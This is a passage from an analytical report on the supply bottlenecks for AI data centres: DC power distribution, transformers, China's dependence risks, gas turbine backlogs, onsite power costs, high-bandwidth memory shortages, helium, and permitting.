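A cable's resistance is inversely proportional to its cross-sectional area, so the new cable can have a quarter of the area and, at the same length, contain a quarter of the copper. The IEA gives the same fourfold reduction.

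Real savings are likely to be smaller. The thinner cable gives off the same heat through a smaller surface, so it runs hotter and may need more copper. The comparison also assumes DC in both cases, but 400-volt supplies normally use three-phase AC, which needs less copper than 400-volt DC. An 800-volt DC supply would need about a third as much copper as an efficient three-wire AC supply.

Switching to DC also removes some of the conversions between the grid and the chip. In the conventional layout described above, power is converted from AC to DC at the batteries, back to AC, and to DC again at the rack, before the power electronics lower its voltage. With 800-volt DC, the site can rectify the power once and send it directly to the racks. If each conversion kept 98% of the energy, four would keep 92% and two would keep 96%. For 100 MW of power, that would save almost 4 MW, along with the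 cooling needed to remove the heat.

Direct current (DC) is harder to interrupt safely than alternating current because it does not regularly drop to zero. In alternating current, the drop to zero at every reversal helps a circuit breaker put out the electric arc that forms as its contacts part. The IEA describes power electronics that can manage faults within microseconds as essential for safety in DC systems and for protecting the very expensive computers.

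Much of the technology comes from electric vehicles and renewable energy, so data centre companies can build on existing work. But the IEA expects many data centres to keep conventional designs or to mix old and new, and even some AI-optimised ones will continue to use 400-volt AC.

### Solid-state transformers

A more ambitious change is to replace some conventional transformers with solid-state ones. A solid-state transformer uses semiconductor switches to turn the incoming power into AC that alternates thousands of times a second, then passes it through an internal transformer. At this higher frequency, the internal transformer's core carries less energy in each cycle, so it can be much smaller. The device can then deliver DC at the voltage the racks need, which allows it to replace both a conventional transformer and a rectifier.

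According to the IEA, solid-state transformers use 70% less material than traditional ones and control power more precisely. Their cores can use ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, instead of scarce grain-oriented steel. But current designs often need more cooling, and at their peak they are less efficient than the best liquid-filled transformers. In April 2026 large-scale versions were not yet commercially available, and the few in use served niche applications. Gordon was still recommending loans, grants and money for demonstration projects in December.

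Solid-state transformers are unlikely to shorten waits much before 2030. They will probably replace the transformers near the server halls before the large ones in high-voltage substations, where the longest delays are. They would also increase demand for silicon carbide, which many of their semiconductor switches use and which the IEA already lists as a bottleneck.

### Dependence on China

China dominates the supply of several parts that the new designs need. The shares below are those the IEA published in April 2026.

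| Component or material | Use in the data centre | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, for gallium nitride power electronics | Lowering the voltage at the rack and chip | 99% of refined supply |
| Silicon carbide power electronics | Converting grid AC to 800-volt DC, then lowering the voltage | around 50% of supply |
| Ferrite cores | Solid-state transformers | around 60% of the world market |
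| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smoothing swings in power use | around 99% of manufacturing capacity |

When one country dominates the supply of a material, buyers risk an interruption even if there is no shortage. They may be able to get all the gallium they want today, but they would have almost no other source if China stopped selling it. Grain-oriented steel, by contrast, is scarce even while trade continues. More factories would ease that kind of shortage, but they would do little to reduce the risk of an interruption if they were all in the same country.

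The Johns Hopkins study illustrates how the two problems combine, although it covers conventional grid equipment and different materials, including copper, steel and nickel. In its high-demand case, a trade disruption that cut supplies from unstable trading partners by up to 70% would widen the US transformer shortfall from almost 15% to about 25%, according to Tuddenham.

The IEA reports that capacity to make power electronics from silicon carbide is limited. It also reports that the rapid growth of Chinese producers drove down prices, bankrupting the leading US producer in 2025. Falling prices usually indicate a surplus, so the basic material may be plentiful while capacity to make finished parts suitable for data centres is short. The bankruptcy shows why companies outside China may hesitate to build alternative factories, even when their customers would like a second source.

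According to the IEA, trade restrictions have already affected batteries and their components, as well as minerals for advanced power electronics. A supply interruption would mostly delay new data centres, because those already running have this equipment installed and would need imports mainly for repairs and replacements.

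## Gas turbines and power plants built on site

Developers can avoid waiting years for a grid connection by building a gas-fired power plant beside the data centre, but many then have to wait for turbines, which can take five years or more to arrive.

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin blades that drive a generator. The largest ones produce hundreds of megawatts. Power companies often add a second turbine that runs on steam made with the exhaust heat, forming a combined-cycle plant. Data centre developers mostly prefer smaller machines, according to the IEA. Aeroderivative turbines, adapted from jet engines, start quickly, and developers can add them one at a time. Large reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a car's, share these advantages. In places with strict limits on noise and air pollution, some developers use fuel cells, which make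 electricity from gas without burning it.

Many of these developers still want a grid connection. Some plan to use both sources permanently. Others want a "bridge to power", a plant that runs the site until the connection is ready and then serves as backup. The largest data centre to have relied mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, took the bridge approach. It started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, then scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries.

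That plan works only if the turbines arrive well before the grid connection. The IEA warns that a developer who waits five years for turbines, then needs permits, construction and perhaps a bigger gas pipeline, may do no better than one who stayed in the connection queue.

### The queue for turbines

Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 to their highest level in 25 years and the second-highest on record. US buyers ordered roughly 54 GW, and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the market, so the world total was about 130 GW. The IEA puts the leading manufacturers' combined capacity at 50–60 GW a year. At that rate, they would need more than two years to fill the 2025 orders, even if they had no earlier orders to fill.

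The consultancy Wood Mackenzie finds a smaller gap between orders and manufacturing capacity. It put orders at 110 GW at the end of 2025 and capacity at 60–70 GW, but also described waits of six years, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026).

Orders have accelerated since. JPMorgan analysts counted about 38 GW of orders in the second quarter of 2026, a quarterly record and 71% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 in *订单量创历史新高，又一产业被AI“带飞”* (2026). That was 29% more than in the first quarter, which implies about 67 GW for the half-year. This is more than the IEA estimates the leading manufacturers can make in a full year.

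By July, the American manufacturer GE Vernova was already taking reservations for gas turbines to be delivered in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Its orders and reservations had reached 122 GW by the end of September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Building 122 GW of turbines would take about six years at 20 GW a year, the rate the company planned to reach by the middle of 2026.

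Its German competitor Siemens Energy had firm orders for about 60 GW at the end of March and no free production slots before its 2028 financial year. Slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. The company expected firm orders and reservations to total 90–100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global.

These totals are more reliable than a connection queue, but they can also include projects that never go ahead. A reservation holds a place in the factory's schedule before the customer has placed a firm order, and Siemens Energy expects reservations to become orders in six to twelve months on average. The IEA describes a "scarcity mentality", in which companies hurry to secure turbines because waits are growing and prices are rising. Some will probably reserve turbines for projects that are never built, and everyone behind them will wait longer until they give up those slots.

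Turbine prices have risen steeply. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50% higher than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). The JPMorgan analysts found that a combined-cycle turbine for delivery in 2031 costs as much as three times last year's price.

Some data centre developers are looking for used turbines instead, EconoTimes reports. A used turbine can shorten the wait for one project, but developers can buy only those that other owners are willing to sell.

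### How much of the demand comes from data centres

The IEA cautions against blaming AI for all this. Buyers outside the United States increased their orders by a third in 2025, although data centres contribute little to growth in electricity demand in most of those countries. Ireland and Malaysia are among the few exceptions.

Data centres matter more to turbine orders in the United States, but how much more is unclear. The agency could trace only about 5.4 GW of the 54 GW ordered, or 10%, to projects that will power data centres directly. Another 24 GW was for states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Utilities there may have ordered turbines partly to serve data centres through the grid. The remaining 25 GW or so was for other states, where orders also rose sharply as factories returned to the country and electricity replaced other fuels.

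These figures give a rough range for 2025:

5.4 ÷ 130 = 4% of world orders, counting only direct purchases

(5.4 + 24) ÷ 130 = 23%, counting every order in the data centre states

The upper figure is too high, because utilities in states such as Texas and Virginia would have bought some turbines anyway. The range also leaves out data centres in other countries, which would raise it slightly.

Data centres appear to account for a larger share of the growth in orders than of the total. If world orders rose by 70% to 130 GW, the increase was about 54 GW. Buyers outside the United States accounted for about 19 GW of that, and US buyers for the other 35 GW, or roughly two-thirds. Data centres could therefore have caused a substantial part of the increase, even if they were not the main cause worldwide.

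In late 2026, data centre operators make up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas equipment customers, according to ServerNews, though their share of gigawatts may be quite different. Even if AI companies cut back sharply, most of the turbine queue would probably remain.

### How fast manufacturers are expanding

Manufacturers had a long period of weak orders before this boom, and the large ones are expanding cautiously. The IEA found that they are mainly trying to increase output from their existing factories, while some small manufacturers have more ambitious plans. The table gives the plans the IEA listed in April 2026.

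| Manufacturer | Plan |
|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028 |
| Siemens Energy | from 17 GW in 2024 to an average of 22 GW in 2025–27, then 30 GW by 2028–30 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | 30% more capacity |
| Caterpillar (small turbines) | 250% more than its 2022 peak of 1.2 GW, by 2030 |
| Boom Supersonic | 2 GW by 2028 |
| Bloom Energy (fuel cells) | 2 GW by 2026 |

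GE Vernova has since set a target of 30 GW a year by 2030, according to 中财网's *海外燃机巨头订单暴增134% 全球燃气发电需求井喷* (2026). If GE Vernova and Siemens Energy both meet their targets, they will together make about 60 GW a year by then, as much as all the leading manufacturers could make in early 2026. That would shorten waits considerably, but only if orders fell from the present rate of well over 100 GW a year.

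Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is also returning to the US market. However, expansion planned for 2030 comes too late for a data centre due to open in 2028.

### How many turbines a 1 GW site needs

Developers who build their own plants also need spare turbines. Operating data show that gas turbines are available to run 85–95% of the year, with the rest lost to breakdowns and maintenance. Data centres typically aim to have power for 99.999% to 99.9999% of the year, or all but about five minutes to half a minute. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre without a grid connection needs 1.3–1.7 GW of generating capacity, or more, to be reliable enough.

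Suppose the site uses 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, and that a fault in one has no effect on the others. Ten turbines can supply 1 GW, but all ten are available together only 60% of the time:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

With *n* turbines, the chance that at least ten can run is the sum, for every *k* from 10 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* turbines out of *n*. Each extra turbine makes a shortfall much rarer.

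| Turbines | Installed capacity | Chance that at least ten can run | Time below 1 GW in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | 59.9% | about 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 99.69% | 27 hours |
| 14 | 1.4 GW | 99.96% | under 4 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 99.995% | 28 minutes |
| 16 | 1.6 GW | 99.9994% | 3 minutes |

Sixteen turbines meet the 99.999% target, and seventeen would meet the stricter one. Thirteen would be less reliable than a weak grid in an advanced economy, where outages can total 5–10 hours a year. A data centre on such a grid meets its target by using batteries and backup generators. An onsite plant could use them too, so a developer may accept fewer turbines and more backup.

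By the same arithmetic, the hypothetical 100 MW data centre from the earlier sections would need sixteen 10 MW turbines. A data centre can also still do some work when it has less than full supply. With nine out of ten turbines running, the operator loses a tenth of its maximum power and might cope by pausing some work.

Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each failure removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. The next table uses the IEA's assumed capital costs to compare the smallest plant of each type that meets the 99.999% target, again with 95% availability.

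| Turbine size | Turbines needed | Installed capacity | Cost per kW | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 28 | 1.4 GW | $2,500 | $3.5 billion |
| 100 MW | 16 | 1.6 GW | $2,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 200 MW | 10 | 2.0 GW | $1,650 | $3.3 billion |
| 300 MW | 9 | 2.7 GW | $1,450 | $3.9 billion |

The 300 MW turbines do badly partly because three of them supply just under 1 GW, so the site always needs four. Total cost hardly changes for turbines between 50 and 200 MW, so a developer can choose whichever size arrives first. In a shortage, the smaller plant also has the advantage of using less manufacturing capacity.

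Turbine availability matters more than turbine size. If each turbine were available 85% of the time, the site would need 22 turbines of 100 MW to meet the same target, 38% more than at 95% availability. The agency puts this increase at 25–45%, depending on the size of the turbines and the reliability required.

### When turbines fail together

All these figures depend on the turbines failing independently. If they share one gas pipeline, a single interruption can stop them all, and adding a seventeenth turbine would not prevent that.

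Suppose the pipeline fails to deliver gas for 0.01% of the year, or 53 minutes. A site with sixteen turbines would then be short of power for about 56 minutes a year instead of about three. Power would be available for just under 99.99% of the year, and adding turbines could not raise it above 99.99%. Turbines of the same model can also share a design fault, and a failure in a common control system could shut down the whole plant.

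The calculation treats turbine outages as independent, so it assumes that they sometimes overlap by chance. This is a little pessimistic, because some outages are for maintenance, which the operator can schedule for one turbine at a time, in a season when demand is low.

A developer can guard against a pipeline failure by buying turbines that also run on liquid fuel and storing that fuel on site, or by installing diesel generators. Both options add to the cost and require more permits.

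### What the electricity costs

The IEA finds that in the United States, power from an onsite gas plant usually costs more than grid power, even with cheap gas and turbines that are available 95% of the time. Large industrial customers pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for grid power in states such as Louisiana and Texas. If the turbines are available only 85% of the time, onsite power costs about $180–220 per MWh.

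For these estimates the agency assumes that the plant turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, that capital costs 7% a year and that the data centre draws 70% of its maximum power on average. It puts the price of US gas at about $4 per million British thermal units (MBtu). One megawatt-hour is 3.41 MBtu, so the fuel for each one costs:

3.41 ÷ 0.4 × $4 = $34 in the United States

3.41 ÷ 0.4 × $12 = $102 in Europe, at the average gas price in 2025

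Fuel therefore makes up less than a fifth of the $180–220. Most of the remainder pays for the turbines, including spares that seldom run. Turbine prices continued to rise later in 2026, so the April estimates are probably too low for anyone ordering now.

Industrial customers in the European Union pay an average of $150 per MWh for grid electricity. In Europe, onsite gas power from a plant as reliable as the local grid costs $190–300 per MWh, and the fuel alone costs two-thirds as much as grid electricity. The agency gives this higher cost as a main reason why nearly all onsite gas projects are in the United States.

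A developer may still accept the higher price to open sooner. At 70% of its maximum, a 1 GW site uses about 6.1 million MWh a year. If it pays $180–220 instead of $60, the extra cost is:

6.1 million × $120 = about $0.7 billion a year

6.1 million × $160 = about $1 billion a year

That is a lot of money, but energy accounts for only about 20% of data centre investment in the IEA's central projection, and most of the rest goes on servers and other equipment. A company that has already bought servers could lose more by leaving them switched off than by paying for onsite power. The case for onsite power is weaker for a developer who has not yet bought servers and could wait, or could build where the grid has spare capacity.

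Data centres also take time to fill, which raises the cost of each unit of electricity from an onsite plant. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation cited by the IEA, found that the very large facilities it studied used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, and smaller sites with several tenants used 57%. A developer would ideally buy turbines gradually as servers arrive, but with waits of five years, it may have to order them all at the start and leave some idle.

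### Why onsite plants need batteries

An AI data centre can change its power draw faster than any turbine can respond. When thousands of accelerators work on one training run, they all calculate at once and then pause together to exchange data. In one case the IEA cites, a block of training servers went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

A typical aeroderivative turbine takes about five minutes to start and reach full output. Once running, it can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute. For a 100 MW turbine, that is 50 MW a minute, so in a quarter of a second it adds only 0.2 MW of the 24 MW that the servers need. Adding the full 24 MW would take 29 seconds.

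On a large grid, many power plants share the effect of a sudden change in demand, although it can still disturb the supply nearby. An isolated plant has to absorb all of it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops, and protective equipment may then disconnect the site. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines keep producing more power than the site uses, so the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

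Batteries are fast enough to cover the difference, and they can take in power as well as supply it. In the example, the shortfall starts at 24 MW and shrinks to zero over 29 seconds, so the battery has to provide:

½ × 24 MW × 29 s = 348 megajoules, or about 97 kilowatt-hours

A large electric car's battery stores about as much energy but could not deliver 24 MW, so the site needs a battery built for high power, even though each swing draws little energy from it. Training runs repeat these swings constantly. The turbines would run at a fairly steady level while the batteries charge and discharge to absorb the swings.

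For swings that last only thousandths of a second, operators add capacitors, which store a small charge and release it faster than batteries can. Capacitors also reduce battery wear from constant cycling. Software can smooth the load too, sometimes by running unneeded calculations on the chips during pauses, though these waste electricity. Data centres had about 5 GW of onsite battery storage in 2025, not counting the short-duration batteries in their backup systems.

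### How much developers are actually building

Developers have announced far more onsite capacity than they have started to build. The IEA counts more than 100 GW of gas-fired capacity planned worldwide for data centres' own use, of which only about 13 GW is outside the United States. Around 5.6 GW is under construction.

To check progress on the ground, the agency used satellite images of 63 planned plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW.

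| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction not started | nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings or other structures visible | 6% | 11% |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | about 5% |

In one year, work started on about 7 GW of this capacity, but the completed share did not grow. The images cannot show why. Some developers may be waiting for turbines, others may lack permits, money or a customer, and some may never have seriously intended to build. Clearing a site costs far less than buying turbines, so developers may start clearing before they have secured any.

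The IEA projects that data centres will have 15–27 GW of onsite gas capacity by 2030, between a seventh and about a quarter of what developers have planned. After allowing for spare turbines, that would meet 9–20 GW of demand. The lower projection looks easy to reach, because the tracked sites where work had begun by February 2026 added up to about 13 GW. To reach the upper one, developers would need to start and finish roughly as much again within four years, during a turbine shortage.

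The agency expects onsite plants to cover 6–13% of the growth in US data centre capacity to 2030, leaving the rest dependent on the grid.

### Small nuclear reactors

Small modular reactors, which companies hope to build largely in factories, could eventually power data centres without gas. They will supply little power before about 2030, when the IEA expects the first commercial ones to start operating. Technology companies have signed agreements with reactor developers for 45 GW, but these do not yet have firm financing, and the first few reactors would supply only a small part of that capacity.

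Existing nuclear plants can help sooner. Microsoft has agreed to buy about 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner aims to restart in 2027. From 2024 to early 2026, AI-related companies signed contracts for 7.1 GW of conventional nuclear power, mostly from existing plants. A restart or an upgrade gives the grid more electricity, but a contract with a reactor that is already running mainly changes who pays for its output, unless the money keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed.

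## Memory chips and chip packaging

Since late 2025, manufacturers have not had enough memory to build AI servers as fast as their customers want. The IEA describes memory as a binding constraint on the production of these servers, which means that easing any other shortage would not speed production.

### How manufacturers build an accelerator

An accelerator combines a processor with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Different companies usually make the processor and the memory. Both parts start as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory prints circuits on the wafer, then cuts it into small rectangles called dies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor dies for Nvidia. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the memory.

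Ordinary computers use working memory called DRAM, usually in chips a few centimetres from the processor. An accelerator can calculate much faster than that memory can deliver data, so it would be idle most of the time. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking DRAM dies and running thousands of tiny vertical connections through them. The stack sits within millimetres of the processor and exchanges data with it over many short wires at once.

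In packaging, the last stage of chip production, the manufacturer encloses the silicon in a protective casing that also distributes power and carries away heat. For an accelerator, the manufacturer must first mount the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base whose wiring is too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Few factories can do this work, and a mistake can ruin several expensive parts.

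The owner of a desktop computer can add memory later, but nobody can add HBM to an accelerator after packaging. A manufacturer without enough memory therefore can't ship the accelerators and fill the gaps afterwards. Suppose it has 1,000 processors, 6,400 HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity for 900 accelerators, each of which needs one processor and eight stacks. It can finish:

min(1,000, 6,400 ÷ 8, 900) = min(1,000, 800, 900) = 800 accelerators

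The other 200 processors stay in storage. Doubling the packaging capacity would not increase output, but another 800 memory stacks would raise it to 900 accelerators, at which point packaging would become the limit.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

In 2025, limited packaging capacity was holding back high-end chips. According to the IEA, memory also became a constraint in the second half of that year. The agency's chart of current bottlenecks still includes advanced packaging.

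The agency attributes the memory shortage mainly to growing demand from AI. The leading accelerator systems had less than 150 gigabytes (GB) of memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 GB by 2027. An AI model has to be in memory while it runs. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. In 2023 it would have needed at least seven of the leading systems, plus memory for the temporary data that it needs for each user.

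HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, because the vertical connections take up space on each die and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. A factory that switches to HBM therefore gives up about 3 GB of ordinary memory for every gigabyte of HBM it gains.

In the IEA's Base Case, its central projection, annual accelerator shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030. If the average accelerator also had three times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2030, manufacturers would need 6.6 times as much HBM.

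Buyers could at first draw on memory stocks, which fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' in late 2025. This added roughly 14 weeks' supply, equal to about a quarter of a year's production. The stocks could be used only once, which helps explain why the shortage seemed so sudden. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026.

High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new chip factory takes about two years to start operating. One begun in October 2025, around the time the shortage emerged, would open around October 2027 and then need time to reach full output.

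### Where the 25 GW ceiling comes from

The IEA cites an estimate by analysts that current HBM production can support at most about 25 GW of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. It does not set out their assumptions, but a ceiling of this kind follows from a simple relationship:

Server capacity per year = HBM output ÷ HBM per accelerator × power per accelerator

An illustrative calculation starts with a Blackwell rack of 72 chips, which uses 130 kW, or about 1.8 kW per accelerator including its share of the rack's other equipment. It assumes that each accelerator has 200 GB of HBM and that manufacturers produce 2.8 billion GB a year, a figure chosen to reproduce the analysts' result.

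2.8 billion GB ÷ 200 GB = 14 million accelerators

14 million × 1.8 kW = 25.2 million kW, or about 25 GW

If the racks in the hypothetical 100 MW data centre use 60 MW, it needs about 33,000 of these accelerators and 6.7 million GB of HBM. A year's HBM production would be enough for roughly 420 such data centres.

The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Change | Accelerators per year | Server capacity per year |
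|---|---|---|
| None | 14 million | 25 GW |
| HBM output rises by half | 21 million | 38 GW |
| HBM per accelerator doubles | 7 million | 13 GW |
| Power per accelerator doubles | 14 million | 50 GW |
| HBM and power per accelerator both double | 7 million | 25 GW |

If each accelerator used more power, the 25 GW ceiling would rise even with the same number of chips. The ceiling therefore limits how much electricity demand new AI servers can create, but it is a poor measure of how much computing they can do.

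The trend towards more memory per accelerator lowers the ceiling. At 1,000 GB each, the same HBM output would supply only 2.8 million accelerators, and each would have to draw 9 kW to keep the total at 25 GW. If Nvidia's planned 600 kW racks held 72 accelerators, each would account for 8.3 kW and the total would be 23 GW. With more accelerators per rack, the total would be lower. HBM output probably has to keep growing just to stop the ceiling from falling.

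New factories are the main way to raise output, but manufacturers can also convert ordinary memory production lines to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or make fewer defective stacks. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99% chance of being sound, 89% of stacks will work (0.99¹²). Raising that chance to 99.5% would increase the share of working stacks to 94% and yield about 6% more HBM from the same wafers. Accelerator designers could also use less memory per chip, though customers want more.

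The International Energy Agency bases its electricity projections on server shipments. Its Base Case has about 20 GW of accelerated servers added per year by 2030, not counting cooling or conventional servers. There is enough memory for that growth, but not for growth much faster than that while the memory shortage lasts.

Electricity use will grow by less than these capacities suggest. Running 25 GW of servers at full power all year would take 219 TWh, whereas the agency expects data centre consumption to rise by an average of 93 TWh a year to 2030. Servers usually draw less than their rated power, and some new servers replace old ones.

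### How long the shortage will last

In April 2026, the IEA expected the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It based that date on a 2025 forecast by the market research company IDC. Later statements from memory makers and IDC point to a longer shortage.

Samsung told investors in July that the memory shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026). In October his company warned that the shortage could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). Both companies are investing more in factories, but Wang (*Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, 2026) reports that increasingly complex manufacturing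 limits how fast they can add capacity.

These companies benefit from predicting a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. By October, SK Hynix had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, and Samsung was moving 60–70% of its capacity to binding multi-year contracts. Such contracts give hyperscalers some protection from the shortage, but smaller companies without them have to compete for the remaining supply.

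IDC, which does not sell memory, has also moved its forecast later. In March, Ubrani and Reith (2026) of IDC expected shortages well into 2027. By December, IDC expected relief only in the second half of 2028, as Gangwar reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Even then, memory makers are likely to supply AI and other servers first. The IEA's forecast that shortages will last until at least the end of 2027 still holds, but that date now looks too early for a recovery.

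Memory chip makers have enough money to expand faster. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, 80% of its revenue. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity that year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. The remaining obstacles are the time and difficulty of building factories, and perhaps the fear of building too many.

That fear is reasonable, since memory has a long history of shortages followed by gluts. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' concern that spending on AI data centres could end in another glut. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also discusses the risk of future overcapacity. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, despite record profits. Ganglani attributes part of the fall to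 fears that delays in data centre construction will slow AI spending.

Delays elsewhere could therefore ease the memory shortage by reducing orders, although so far some buyers have kept ordering. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) describes data centre operators securing chips before they have the power to run them. Accelerators stored in a warehouse tie up scarce HBM, while another operator with a finished building may be waiting for them.

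The research company TrendForce expects supply and demand for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, to start coming back into balance in the second half of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Smartphone slowdown expected to ease NAND Flash shortages from 2H27*. Weak sales of phones and laptops will free up some supply. But flash cannot replace HBM, so more flash would do little to raise the 25 GW ceiling.

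### What it has done to phones and computers

Phone and computer makers have borne much of the memory shortage because they compete with AI companies for the same factories and usually cannot pay as much. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity, according to IDC's December figures.

World smartphone shipments fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest fall IDC has recorded for any quarter. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory cost phone makers about four and a half times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly price increases had slowed from 50–100% to a little over 10%, but prices were already very high.

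IDC's forecasts for 2027 worsened sharply over the year. In February, IDC (2026) still expected phone sales to recover in 2027.

| Change in shipments | February 2026 forecast | December 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, 2026 | −12.9% | −14.0% |
| Phones, 2027 | +1.9% | −12.6% |
| Phones, 2028 | +5.2% | +3.1% |
| PCs, 2026 | −11.3% | −13.9% |
| PCs, 2027 | about flat | −11.2% |
| PCs, 2028 | rebound | +4.0% |

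According to the December forecast, manufacturers will ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025. PC shipments will fall to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. The average phone will cost $682 in 2027, up about 50% from roughly $455 in 2025.

Cheap phones are affected most because memory makes up more of their cost and their buyers are less able to pay extra. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Apple's shipments should fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

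AI servers can have such an effect because each gigabyte of HBM uses wafer capacity that could have produced three gigabytes of ordinary memory. The wafers behind the illustrative 2.8 billion GB of HBM could therefore have produced 8.4 billion GB of ordinary memory, enough for about a billion phones with 8 GB each. The loss to phone makers is smaller than this, because manufacturers would not have built some of that capacity without AI demand.

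### Helium and the war in the Middle East

Chipmakers also need helium to cool wafers and equipment. It conducts heat exceptionally well for a gas and does not react with other chemicals, so it can carry heat away without contaminating the chips. The IEA finds that no current substitute matches it for making high-performance chips. A physicist told Marketplace that neon, which is also unreactive, might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

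Qatar extracts helium from natural gas and supplied about a third of the world's total before the war. Strikes in early 2026 damaged its plants, and the disruption in the Strait of Hormuz held up shipments. According to reports from March, Qatar's annual helium exports were cut by around 14%, but the temporary loss was far larger, at about a third of world production.

The chip industry looked badly exposed to a helium shortage. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *the global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*. Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Companies cannot easily build large reserves, because suppliers ship helium as a liquid close to absolute zero, and it must usually reach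 the buyer within 45 days or it warms up and escapes. Chipmakers can store about six weeks' supply, according to a consultant cited by Tom's Hardware.

Chip output nevertheless seems to have held up. Helium spot prices more than doubled early in the war, but the feared shortage never came, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, which credits long-term supply contracts. Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026) reports that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad production disruptions at the end of July. By then the helium supply had been disrupted for more than four months, far longer than a six-week stock could have covered.

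Recycling helped reduce the need for new helium. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. A company that recycled nothing would need to buy five to ten times as much for the same work.

Chipmakers also found other suppliers. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more helium and other noble gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). But China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. The ban could tighten the market further, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East* (Hsiao, 2026).

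There is no good evidence that the helium disruption reduced chip production or caused the memory shortage, which began months before the war. In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had not heard of any chip plant closing for lack of helium. Small cuts to output may have gone unreported, since companies prefer to reassure their customers. SK Hynix's record revenue does not rule out such cuts, because memory prices rose so much.

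It did raise costs. The Japanese gas supplier Nippon Sanso increased its helium prices by more than 30% from July (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). The move to American helium also leaves Asian chipmakers more dependent on a single country, the United States, which sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

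## Permits, local opposition and finance

A developer that has secured chips, transformers and a grid connection still needs permits and finance. The IEA has charted how long it expects shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory to last, but the chart does not cover permits, local opposition or finance. It is harder to predict how long these will limit growth, because a council vote or a lender's refusal can end a project in a day, while the same project may meet no resistance a few miles away.

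### The permits a data centre needs

Local authorities make most of the permitting decisions for US data centres, starting with land use. If the zoning rules already allow data centres on a plot, the company can build there "by right" and usually needs only site plan approval. Otherwise, it must request a rezoning, which elected officials typically decide after public hearings. Residents have the most influence at this stage because the officials are free to refuse.

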